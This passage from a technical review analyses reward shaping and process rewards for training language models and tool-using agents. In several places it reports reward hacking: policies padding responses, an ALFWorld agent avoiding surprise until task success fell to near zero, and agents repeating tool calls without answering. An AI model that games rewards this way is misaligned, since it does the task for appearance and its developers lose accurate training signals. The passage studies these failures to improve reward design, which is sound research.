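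The advice about weak and strong provers still holds after this correction, because the covariance is close to zero for both. Best-of-K provers also look safer than the original theorem suggests. Their success rate rises with the model's own, so adding their progress never reverses the order of two steps as long as the provers are updated along with the model. The provers in the Gemma runs stayed fixed during training, so this guarantee did not apply to them.

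### A log-ratio that contains its own potential

Progress can also be computed without a prover, using the probabilities that two language models assign to the same text. This method is based on a formula that Rafailov and colleagues derive for training with a KL penalty.

Let V*(s) be the highest expected value of future rewards minus KL charges from state s, and let s′ be the state after token a. Apart from the charge for the token itself, choosing a is worth r(s, a) + V*(s′). The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by an exponential of this worth:

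π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp( ( r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s) ) / β )

Here V*(s) also serves as the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

We can compute the left side from just two probabilities. The right side is the original reward plus potential-based shaping with V* as the potential. V* is zero once the response has ended, so the log-ratios add up to the total reward minus V*(x) (see the third section).

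In the running example, with the outcome reward alone, β = 0.1, and a reference model that writes the four responses equally often, V*(x) is 0.931. The optimal policy writes A half the time, twice as often as the reference model, so A's log-ratio is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.069, which equals 1 − 0.931. The log-ratio of C is −0.931. These log-ratios differ by exactly 1, as do the outcome rewards of A and C.

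However, nobody has π* before training, since finding it is the purpose of training. Rafailov and colleagues approximate it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. They prove that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward, so a log-ratio always contains a shaped version of some reward, though that reward may not be the one intended. In one example, they inserted a false salary and a false job title into a summary, and both errors stood out in the log-ratios.

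In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show examples that look worse, where log-ratios from a DPO model assign large rewards to line breaks but not to the decisive numbers in a word problem. They argue that a token's probability reflects how natural it is as well as how good it is, so a mistake can score highly when the model is confident in it.

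### Implicit process rewards

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turned the log-ratio into a way of training PRMs without step labels. They define the score of a complete response y as

r_φ(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

and train the language model π_φ so that this score predicts whether the final answer is correct. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the score is a sum with one term per token. Those terms are the implicit process rewards.

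The sum up to any point is the prefix's score, β log E[ exp(r_φ(y)/β) ], where the average is over the reference model's possible completions of the response. This holds because π_φ's probabilities for all continuations also sum to 1. The prefix score is an exponential average of the outcome score, although Yuan and colleagues call it an exact expectation. An exponential average lies between the ordinary average and the maximum, and at β = 0.05, the value they use, it is close to the maximum. If 1% of the continuations score one point more than the rest, the prefix scores 0.77 more than the rest, whereas an ordinary average would be only 0.01 more. Implicit rewards can therefore rate a weak prefix as generously as the hard labels in *Math-Shepherd* do.

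Such generous token rewards cannot change which response has the highest return, because the process rewards always sum to r_φ(y), however they are divided among the tokens. Implicit rewards therefore amount to a second, learned outcome reward. If r_φ gave one score to all correct responses and a lower score to all wrong ones, the ranking of policies would be unchanged. Distortion arises only when r_φ departs from that pattern, and padding can raise the return only if it raises the learned score of the whole response.

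The reward-to-go from token t onwards is r_φ(y) minus the score of the prefix. The prefix is already fixed when the model chooses token t, so subtracting its score creates no extra incentive either. For a fixed π_φ, the expected gradient is the same as if the model received all of r_φ(y) at the end.

### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, used these rewards for reinforcement learning in PRIME. The policy, the PRM and the reference model all start as the same language model, so every process reward is zero at first. In each round:

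1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts, and a program checks the answers (for code, it runs tests).
2. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The two models' log-ratio gives a reward for every token.
4. The PRM trains on the same responses, using only the results of the checks.
5. The policy trains on the process and outcome rewards together.

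The fourth step limits how long an error in the learned score can last. If the policy finds a kind of wrong response that scores too highly, those responses enter the PRM's training data labelled as wrong. When Cui and colleagues froze the PRM instead, it got steadily worse at telling correct responses from wrong ones during training, while updated PRMs improved. A PRM they first trained on 500,000 additional responses did worse than one that started from the policy's initial model, even when they updated both.

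The table gives average scores on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Training | Steps | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only | 240 | 36.9% |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0% |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9% |

PRIME needed 40% as many steps to match the outcome-only run's training reward, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step took longer because PRIME also trains the PRM. The paper reports 24% extra time per step, but its measured times of 680 and 531 seconds differ by 28%. With either figure, PRIME reached the same training reward about twice as fast. In longer runs of 800 steps, it kept a lead of 3.7%.

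In PRIME, Cui and colleagues reduce noise by subtracting the other responses' average process reward from every token's reward before adding up the results. This breaks the link between the process rewards and the learned outcome score. As with PURE's early baseline, the number of subtractions depends on the length of the response, so a positive average favours short responses and a negative one favours long ones.

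It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from feedback on individual tokens. Cui and colleagues compared two uses of the same PRM. In one, the prefix score served only as a baseline, so each token's credit was R minus that score. In the other, the PRM supplied rewards, as in PRIME, so each token's credit was R + r_φ(y) minus the prefix score. The second version did much better, and they conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the two versions differ only by r_φ(y), which is the same for every token in a response. Both make the same token-level adjustment, so the improvement in this comparison came from adding r_φ(y) as a second outcome reward. A run that gave r_φ(y) once, at the end, would show whether spreading it over the tokens adds anything.

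### Later work on token rewards

If the step rewards add up to a learned outcome score, most of the remaining disagreement is about how to divide that score among the steps. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that training fits only the scores of complete responses, but the method then also uses the learned model to score prefixes. With limited data, the prefix scores can be poor even when the totals are right, so the paper proposes learning prefix values directly.

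*RED* has the same mismatch, because it applies a reward model trained on complete responses to every prefix and gives each token the change in score. In question-answering tests with three language models, it still did better than ordinary PPO, which gives the score once at the end, while the attention-based shares of Chan and colleagues did worse. All three methods preserve the optimum of the same learned score, so this shared property cannot explain the differences between them. Preserving the optimum also does not protect against errors in the reward model, because the response with the highest score remains optimal even if people would dislike it.

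Instead of using the log-ratio, Chen and colleagues train a separate model, Q-RM, on preference pairs to give every token a score approximating its optimal action value, Q*. The policy then gets credit for each token's own score, without summing over later tokens or separately checking the answer. This would be correct if the scores were exact, because choosing the token with the highest Q* at every point is optimal. Choosing the token with the highest prover advantage is not necessarily optimal, because that advantage describes what a different policy would achieve. But Q-RM's scores can be wrong, and without an outcome reward, nothing in its training objective corrects them.

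Under PPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 5.85 points higher on mathematics problems when trained with Q-RM than with an outcome reward model, and 4.56 points higher than with a process reward model. Under REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm, the differences were 4.70 and 5.73 points. The outcome reward model sometimes judged finished responses more accurately than Q-RM, yet training with it produced a weaker policy. The reward model in these runs had 70 billion parameters and the policy only 3 billion, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen with a policy learning from a reward model of its own size.

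*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the log-ratio to tasks with several turns. It uses the previous version of the policy as the reference, so the reference changes during training. The method learns from comparisons between trajectories, so it can handle graded outcomes, whereas PRIME, according to the paper, is limited to right-or-wrong ones. The step rewards still add up to a learned score for the whole trajectory.

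The log-ratio has that property, but not every method called implicit does. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the word for any PRM that learns without being given step labels, including FreePRM, which derives its step labels from whether the final answer was correct. If such a model gives every step of a response a score near 1, the sum of the scores grows with the number of steps, so a policy can again increase its reward by padding its responses.

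## If an invariant reward cancels out, how can it speed up training?

Potential-based shaping does not change the optimal policy because its rewards cancel over a complete response. This also limits how much they can help training. When training uses the full sampled return, shaping changes only the noise in the updates. It changes their average direction only if the learner relies on a learned value function, or if the training code processes the step rewards so that they no longer cancel.

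### Shaping acts as a baseline

With a discount factor of 1 and a terminal potential of zero, the shaping rewards from step h to the end add up to

[Φ(s_{h+1}) − Φ(s_h)] + [Φ(s_{h+2}) − Φ(s_{h+1})] + … + [0 − Φ(s_H)] = −Φ(s_h)

The state s_h is the text that already exists when the model chooses step h, so the choice cannot affect this sum. The sum is therefore a baseline, and the expected gradient stays the same. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* and add that shaping can increase the variance of the gradient.

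Suppose the model reaches a correct answer from some prefix 20% of the time. The mean squared credit for the next step is a rough measure of the noise.

| Potential of the prefix | Credit if the answer is correct | Credit if it is wrong | Mean squared credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shaping) | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 (the true success rate) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 (an overgenerous PRM) | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.65 |

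An accurate potential reduces the noise by a fifth, while a process reward model that overrates a fluent prefix more than triples it, although both preserve the optimal policy.

Even the gain from an accurate potential disappears if the algorithm already has a good baseline. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) show in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* that shaping lowers the action value and the state value by the same Φ(s), so their difference, the advantage, does not change. A value function trained on the shaped rewards learns the original value minus Φ(s), so subtracting it from the shaped return cancels Φ(s).

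### How much does less noise help?

Singh and colleagues tested a step reward equal to the change in the model's own success rate across each segment, estimated from sampled continuations. Its main benefit should be lower noise. The previous section showed that when the prover is identical to the model, this reward gives the same expected update direction as the outcome reward, apart from GRPO's rescaling of each group.

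The table shows how accuracy on MATH problems compared with outcome-only GRPO for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percentage points.

| Compared at equal | Four continuations per cut | One continuation per cut |
|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 | – |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 | −6.8 |
| Training time | −7.8 | −2.2 |

Each update with the four-continuation reward was slightly better, but outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates with the tokens that this reward needed for 50. A learned PRM would need less compute per step than sampling. Still, none of the four dense-reward variants that Singh and colleagues tested beat outcome rewards given equal training time, and one of their alternatives that needed less compute did better. Choosing prompts that the model was likely to solve about half the time raised its accuracy by 0.8 points with the same number of tokens.

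Training could also go badly when the update pointed in a good direction. In a separate comparison at equal numbers of updates, a process weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. Greedy accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the part of the update that distinguished steps within a response stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model was over-optimising the reward, because its output became much more random and moved far from the initial model's.

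### Starting values in value learning

Shaping was designed for agents that learn action values, and it can help them in a way that it cannot help GRPO. A Q-learning agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After each action, it shifts that action's estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate in the next state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn Q-values. One receives shaping rewards based on a potential Φ, while the other receives no shaping rewards but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values in state s. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates.

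The loop from the second section shows why. Suppose the shaped agent's estimates all start at zero. Moving from Start to Middle gives it a shaping reward of 0.099. The other agent receives nothing for the move, but its estimate at Middle is already 0.1, which becomes 0.099 after discounting. Both therefore raise their estimate for the move by the same amount. By induction, their estimates in each state always differ by Φ(s) for every action, so the two agents behave alike if they choose actions by comparing estimates.

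Shaping thus gives the agent a head start, and how much this helps depends on how good the potential is. Wiewiora warns that if the starting estimates are too low, finding a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic starting estimates reduce the search to polynomial time.

GRPO does not estimate action values, so it has none to initialise. Training begins with the existing language model, and a shaping reward does not change that starting point.

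### Estimators that look a few steps ahead

PPO usually trains a value function V alongside the policy. Generalised advantage estimation, the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, uses V to reduce noise. With a discount factor of 1, it computes an error for each step,

δ_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) − V(s_h)

and credits step h with δ_h + λδ_{h+1} + λ²δ_{h+2} + …, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the intermediate values cancel, leaving the full return minus V(s_h). At λ = 0 the credit depends only on the next reward and the change in V. Schulman and colleagues point out that V itself acts as a shaping potential here, with λ as an extra discount on the shaped rewards.

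If a designer adds shaping while V stays fixed, V + Φ replaces V in every error. The credit for step h then changes by

−Φ(s_h) + (1 − λ) × [ Φ(s_{h+1}) + λΦ(s_{h+2}) + λ²Φ(s_{h+3}) + … ]

The first term is the usual baseline. The bracketed term depends on the step the model chooses, so shaping can change the direction of the update for any λ below 1.

In the previous section's example, the model always succeeds after an unusual idea and succeeds 80% of the time after a standard method. The prover's success rates are 0.5 before the choice, 0.2 after the unusual idea and 0.8 after the standard method. We use the prover's rates as the potential and assume that V is still zero everywhere and that one more step finishes the response.

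| λ | Average credit, unusual idea | Average credit, standard method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 |

Below λ = 0.75, training favours the worse step. If n more steps follow the choice and the potential stays constant until the end, training favours the better step only if λ^n > 0.75. At λ = 0.95, that means n can be at most five. If every token counts as a step, the potential determines which step training favours in almost every such comparison.

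An invariant reward can greatly speed up learning because a good potential immediately shows the learner which step was better, though a bad one misleads it just as quickly. The shaped objective still has the right optimum, but the updates no longer follow its gradient.

The effect fades as V improves. When V learns from the shaped rewards, it approaches the true value minus Φ, so V + Φ approaches the true value whatever Φ is. As Schulman and colleagues note, setting λ below 1 introduces bias only while the value function is inaccurate. Shaping therefore helps PPO early in training, before V becomes accurate, much as it does in Q-learning.

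In some recent designs, an invariant term could act only as a baseline. This is true of the step-level training described in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), because γ and λ both equal 1 and there is no estimated value after the last step.

### One total per response in GRPO

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage when the only reward comes at the end.

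Adding an invariant shaping term to this reward leaves every advantage unchanged in every batch, not just on average. The term shifts the total return of every response to the prompt by −αΦ(x), so the group average shifts by the same amount and the standard deviation stays the same. Adding the total progress from the previous section also leaves the advantages unchanged. The return becomes (1 + α)R minus a constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1 + α.

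A reward term that cancels out also can't help when every sampled answer is wrong, although designers often add step rewards for this case. All the returns in the group remain equal, so the policy still isn't updated.

A process reward can change the update only if its total differs between responses. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes one earlier method of this kind, which combines answer correctness with the average step score into a single reward given at the end. When all responses in a group have the same outcome, the outcome reward cancels and only the differences in average step score remain. Those differences can give the update a direction, but the outcomes in that group can't be used to check whether the direction is right.

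A designer can stop the shaping term from vanishing by giving each step its own reward-to-go and subtracting the group's average return. Before division by the standard deviation, the credit for step h is then

R − (average R) − α( Φ(s_h) − Φ(x) )

This is still only a baseline, but with an accurate potential and α = 1, it measures how well the solution was going before step h, which the group average cannot do.

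### Normalising step scores before adding them up

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also tested a version with process rewards. A PRM scores every step of every response in the group. The training code subtracts the mean of all these scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its step to the end of the response.

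*SocialRL* (2026), a paper on training models for conversations, writes this kind of advantage in a form that reveals a problem. Without discounting, it equals

( reward-to-go − μ × number of remaining steps ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's step rewards. *SocialRL* proves that the expected update approaches the right direction as the group grows. Its derivation gives every response the same number of turns, which makes the subtracted amount fixed. A model that decides how many steps to write can change that amount, so it is no longer a baseline. PURE's early baseline had the same fault.

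Even rewards that telescope stop cancelling under this rule. Suppose the success rate from the prompt is 0.5 and each step's reward is the change in the success rate, with the true outcome (1 or 0) as the final value. Every correct response then totals 0.5 and every wrong one totals −0.5. The table shows two groups, each with a two-step and an eight-step response. The last two columns give the totals after the code subtracts the mean from every step.

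| Group | Mean step reward | Two-step response | Eight-step response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Both wrong | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.3 |

The totals within each group were equal before normalisation, so training should not have favoured either response in a group. After normalisation, training encourages short responses to problems the model solves and long responses to problems it fails.

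Unlike these changes in success rate, PRM scores rarely add up to a constant. For the four responses in the running example, the mean step score is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.14. The first step's advantage is −0.16 in A, +1.60 in B, −2.06 in C and +0.62 in D. Normalisation corrects the worst result of plain summation, because the fluent wrong response C now ranks last. But it still discourages the short correct solution A and encourages the empty remark D.

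*DeepSeekMath* nevertheless reports that process rewards worked better than outcome rewards for training a 1.3-billion-parameter model. This is evidence that the method can work, but not that process rewards beat an answer checker, because the outcome rewards also came from a learned reward model. The main training run limited responses to 1,024 tokens, which left little room for padding.

### Small rewards in groups where every attempt fails

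Dividing by the standard deviation can turn trivial score differences into large advantages, as the seventh section showed. When every attempt fails, lowering the process weight does not help, because the division cancels the weight. For example, four failed attempts with process totals of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 have advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and totals a hundred times smaller give the same values.

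*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how destructive this can be. The study covers 74 training runs of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, mostly in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. At each step, the model predicted what it would observe next and received a reward of 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These rewards telescoped, so they could change an episode's total by at most 0.1, compared with a reward of 10 for completing the task.

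All eleven runs that kept this reward alongside the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, the model learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. Its predictions became perfect, but its success rate fell to about zero. Changing one setting at a time in the 4-billion-parameter runs gave the following success rates near the end of training.

| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Success rate |
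|---|---|---|
| None | Mean and standard deviation | 49.5% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation | 1.0% |
| Yes | Mean and standard deviation, skipping groups where all attempts fail | 39.6% |
| Yes | Mean only | 51.6% |
| None | Mean only | 52.6% |

Cutting the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent the collapse, as expected from the arithmetic. Removing the division prevented it, but the prediction reward then brought no benefit. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 1% and 52% is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

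The collapse is consistent with the shaping theorem, because the potential depended on the model's own predictions and the final potential was not zero. Fixing these faults would not have been enough, because the code normalised each step's reward against all the steps in the group and never used the sum, where the rewards cancel. Wang also tried random potentials with the same variance, which the model could not manipulate. Success fell to 23.4%, so amplified noise can do considerable harm without any reward hacking.

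### Responses that reach the length limit

A response that the length limit cuts off needs a final potential of zero, as the second section noted. Its outcome reward should also be zero unless the text already contains a correct answer.

An easy mistake is to subtract the last potential only when the model writes its end marker, which lets a response that hits the length limit keep that potential. Suppose four responses are all wrong, and one is cut off at a potential of 0.9. Under GRPO with one total per response, the unfinished response has an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, at any positive process weight. Training would teach the model to hit the length limit on problems it cannot solve. The same error can occur in PPO if the code adds the value function's estimate at the cutoff, as though the response would continue.

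A tight limit can still cause problems when the terminal potential is set correctly. *TRiMS* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, reports that aggressive truncation leaves few correct responses per group and makes training unstable. When advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a single correct response out of eight has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each correct response when half are correct. *TRiMS* still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that these rare successes do not dominate an update.

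### Process Advantage Signal Shaping and related repairs

*Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes PASS, a method that addresses three faults by processing step scores before GRPO uses them.

PASS normalises process, outcome and format rewards separately. In the running example, this gives a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. Pooling the four outcome rewards with the seventeen step scores would give them +0.71 and −2.73. PASS also groups neighbouring parts of a response with similar scores into chunks and gives each chunk one credit, because the original scores may be finer or coarser than the model's logical decisions. It averages later scores instead of summing them, because summing causes a length bias.

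Wang and colleagues tested PASS with a PRM on mathematics and with a signal from a teacher model on questions that require several facts. They report that PASS had higher single-attempt accuracy than the corresponding GRPO baseline in every setting.

Averaging removes the incentive to add steps when every step has the same score, but it leaves a length bias when the rewards telescope. The two wrong responses above each total −0.5, but the short one averages −0.25 and the long one −0.06, so the long one still scores higher. Separate normalisation also makes the process part about as strong as the outcome part before weighting, even when the raw scores differ very little. In the ALFWorld study, two runs with separate normalisation avoided collapse but reached 27.9% and 32.1% in the final evaluation, below matched runs without the prediction reward.

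Other methods use some of the same repairs. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) adds each step's own normalised score to the outcome advantage without summing later scores, which avoids the step-count term. Tan and colleagues also normalise the process and outcome parts separately. The share of groups in which their process part was active rose from about 30% to 70% during training, as the outcome reward distinguished fewer responses. *PRPO* (2026) warns that when a model trains on process scores alone, low scores on early tokens can drive it towards truncated responses, so it shifts the normalised scores to align them with the outcome advantage.

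*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives step rewards from the policy itself and compares their running totals within each group. It reports 3.4 times the training efficiency of GRPO, 17.5% higher test accuracy and responses about a third shorter. The running total includes the reward for the current step, so the model can influence the credit it receives. The method therefore does more than subtract a baseline, and the shaping theorem does not guarantee that it preserves the optimal policy.

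### Guarantee or direction

When training uses full sampled returns, a process reward whose total is the same for every response to a prompt contributes nothing to the expected gradient. A process reward that does contribute must give some responses different totals, so by the criterion in the third section, it would reverse the ranking given by some outcome reward. A term that separates right from wrong answers by a fixed amount is also safe, but it only strengthens the outcome reward.

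An invariant term can still reduce noise or give a value function a better starting point. To teach the model preferences between steps that the outcome reward does not already teach, a designer needs a term that does not cancel and a separate argument that correct answers stay optimal. Limiting the process weight, or rewarding steps only when the answer is correct, can ensure that correct answers stay optimal in total reward, but the argument must also cover the credit that the training code assigns to each step. In the ALFWorld runs, a bonus that could change the return by at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success, still brought the success rate down to zero.

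## Do the results hold for models that act through tools?

The shaping theorem also covers models that search the web, run code or control a computer over many turns, as long as the potential depends only on what has happened so far and is zero at the end. The looser guarantees can fail for these models. Limiting the process weight, or giving a bonus only when the answer is correct, keeps correct answers optimal when a model only writes text, but either method can make a less reliable policy optimal when the model uses tools.

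### What changes when a tool replies

A model that writes a solution without tools determines every state it reaches, but one that queries a search engine does not know what will come back, so even the best policy may succeed only some of the time. The environment can also return to an earlier state. An agent can open a file, close it and open it again, so if opening a file earns a bonus, the agent can collect it repeatedly, as the bicycle did by circling its starting point.

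Every tool call and reply makes the episode's history longer, so the history never returns to an earlier state. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), a study of agentic in-context learning, therefore defines the potential on the whole history and sets it to zero after the last turn. The shaping rewards then cancel as they do for text, whatever the tools return, so the best actions stay the same.

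### A bonus for every successful call

Suppose an agent has sixteen turns to answer a chemistry question, and each turn is either a tool call or the final answer. It needs two lookups, and a correct answer earns 1. The table compares three additions to this reward:

- a bonus of 0.1 for every call that runs without an error
- a one-time bonus of 0.1 for the first successful lookup
- a potential of 0.1 times the number of successful calls so far, which drops to zero when the episode ends

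| Episode | Bonus for every call | One-time bonus | Potential on the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lookups, correct answer | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Two lookups, 13 useless repeats, correct answer | 2.5 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Sixteen calls, no answer | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0 |

The bonus for every call makes the thirteen useless repeats optimal, and it can even make never answering optimal. On the last turn, another call earns a guaranteed 0.1, so an agent with less than a 10% chance of answering correctly does better by calling again. With the potential, each repeat still earns 0.1 at first, but the last turn subtracts the whole amount, even if the agent runs out of turns.

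### A one-time bonus can still favour the worse choice

A one-time milestone bonus removes the incentive to repeat a call, but it still favours episodes that reach the milestone. Suppose the tool sometimes returns the wrong record, so the agent is correct 80% of the time with the tool and 85% without it.

| Added reward | Expected return without the tool | Expected return with the tool |
|---|---|---|
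| None, or a potential on the history | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| One-time bonus of 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| One-time bonus of 0.1, only if the answer is correct | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Both bonuses make the less accurate choice optimal. For text, the margin condition would allow any one-time bonus below 1, because the best response is certain to be correct. Here the unconditional bonus must stay below 0.05, the difference between the two success rates, and the success rates of other choices may differ by much less. Under Wu and colleagues' general condition, the process reward is safe if it changes each action's optimal value by less than half the smallest gap in value between a best action and a worse one.

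Even when the total bonus is capped, it can still reward tool calls that make success less likely. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025) gives 1 for success, −1 for failure and a bonus of 0.1 for each valid tool-call turn, up to a total bonus of 1. The cap keeps every success above every failure, since a success scores at least 1 and a failure at most 0. But for the same bonus, success scores only 2 more than failure, so each of the first ten valid calls raises the expected reward even if it lowers the chance of success by almost five percentage points.

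*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested a bonus that depends on both tool use and a correct answer, in a model that reasons about images. The model soon relied heavily on its tools, but raising tool use to 100% improved accuracy only marginally.

### Agents that exploited tool-use rewards

Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the clearest measurements in *One Policy Is Enough*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average. One reward was recall, the share of the reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. Another was the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of the agent's own calls that match the reference.

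| Reward | Calls per question | Repeated calls | Episodes with no answer | Recall of tools | Precision of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 18.33 | 49.6% | 97.0% | 98.3% | 19.7% |
| F1 | 3.06 | 1.1% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 94.3% |

Unlike the bonus in the chemistry example, recall did not reward repeats directly. But extra calls carried no penalty and might match the reference, while the final answer earned no reward, so the agent had no incentive to stop.

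The F1 reward fixed the repetition but still did not score the final answer. After a supervised warm-up, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on F1 raised its tool score from 94.8% to 95.9%, while the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. For the Qwen model, that share rose from 65.5% to 68.5%. The test had 200 questions, so the differences are only eleven and six answers.

Rewarding precision alone causes the opposite problem. Suppose a job has four sub-tasks. An agent that solves one of them with a single call has a precision of 1, while an agent that solves all four with five calls has a precision of 0.8. Their F1 scores are 0.40 and 0.89, so F1 ranks the agent that completes the job higher. In *ASTRA* (2026), training on precision alone sharply reduced the number of turns and later collapsed, while training on F1 remained stable.

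*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) keeps a recall reward but subtracts a penalty when the number of tool calls exceeds a budget. The budget is larger for more complex tasks. Removing the penalty lowered the combined result on three benchmarks by about nine points.

*S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that could crop images but stopped using its tools. Its reward included an efficiency term that gave full marks for either zero or one tool call. Because this term did not favour zero calls over one, it cannot by itself explain why the model stopped. According to the paper, each call also brought an extra check on the cropped image, which made another part of the reward harder to earn.

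The revised reward gives a correct answer up to 1.0 with one tool call and 0.8 with none, and gives wrong answers nothing. The model kept using its tools, and this stage of training raised its accuracy on HRBench-4K, a test with high-resolution images, from 86.4% to 91.4%. But the revised reward can also favour unnecessary calls, because a call can increase the expected reward even if it reduces the chance of a correct answer by almost a fifth.

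The size of a bonus relative to the normalised outcome signal also matters. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) limits how often its tool bonus can apply, so that repeating a call adds no further bonus. But the training code adds the 0.1 bonus after normalisation, when the outcome part of the advantage is only about 0.07. At those steps, the bonus can outweigh the evidence about whether the task succeeded.

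*MUA-RL* (2025) avoids these incentives by rewarding only complete success. But an outcome reward does not ensure that an agent uses what its tools return. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes search agents that make calls in the required format and answer correctly without basing their reasoning on the retrieved text. Such an agent is optimal under an outcome reward if it answers as accurately as possible, so preserving the optimal policy cannot rule out this behaviour.

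### TACO's reward for a useful call

*TACO*, introduced in the eighth section, rewards a tool call by how much the call changes the correctness of the model's answer. The model answers questions about images and can write code to crop, enlarge or rotate them. Its answers before and after the call each score 1 if correct, 0 if missing and −1 if wrong, so the reward lies between −2 and 2.

GRPO normalises this reward separately and gives it a weight of 0.15, against 1 for the outcome. TACO also controls which parts of a response receive the outcome advantage. For example, if the model already had the right answer before the call, the code gets no credit for the final answer.

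The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 68.1% on twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent. It took 2.3 seconds per question on the visual-search benchmark V*, compared with 3.6 for that agent. Its average stayed between 67.7% and 68.1% for process weights from 0.05 to 0.5.

Another run used the sum of the two scores as the reward instead of their difference. The model could then earn more by writing its answer early, and its average on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of using the difference, because that run also ended training with a lower accuracy reward than ordinary GRPO.

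The paper uses the 1999 theorem only as a soundness argument for this reward (see the eighth section). Another problem is that the terminal potential is not zero, because TACO keeps the score after the call. The process rewards therefore add up to roughly the final outcome minus the correctness before the call.

Two correct responses can therefore earn different amounts, because the process reward is 0 if the early answer was already right and +2 if it was wrong. TACO applies this advantage to every token, including the reasoning that led to the wrong early answer. The paper proves that writing the answer early cannot raise the reward, but the proof does not cover a model that delays its answer until after the call. Responses got shorter during training, which is some evidence against needless calls.

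### A task with a known optimal policy

Researchers rarely know the optimal policy for a realistic agent, so they cannot check directly whether training preserved it. Wu and colleagues built a task for which they could compute the optimal policy. An agent must identify a hidden target among four possibilities by calling noisy tools, each of which carries a penalty for use. One tool indicates which pair contains the target, and two specialist tools each distinguish the members of one pair. The first tool may reveal little about the exact target, but it shows which specialist to call next.

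They trained small transformers with three rewards. The first was the outcome reward, and the second added potential-based shaping to it. The third replaced the outcome reward with a score for the immediate gain in certainty, and credited each step only with its own score. The table shows the models' choices on 1,024 histories where the optimal policy chooses differently from a policy that looks only one call ahead.

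| Training reward | Chose the optimal action | Chose the one-step action |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| Outcome plus shaping | 87.9% | 8.8% |
| Immediate progress only | 11.4% | 86.5% |

Shaping preserved the learned behaviour but did not improve it. These runs used full returns, so shaping could act only as a baseline, as described in the previous section.

Wu and colleagues then kept the step scores fixed and varied the discount factor, which sets how much later scores count towards a step's credit. The scores were based on the exact probabilities of the four targets, which rules out errors in judging the evidence. When later scores had little weight, the models mostly chose the one-step action. They switched to the optimal action at a discount factor between 0.5 and 0.7. The actions that were optimal under the reward matched the outcome-optimal ones on every test history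 only once the discount factor reached a value between 0.90 and 0.95.

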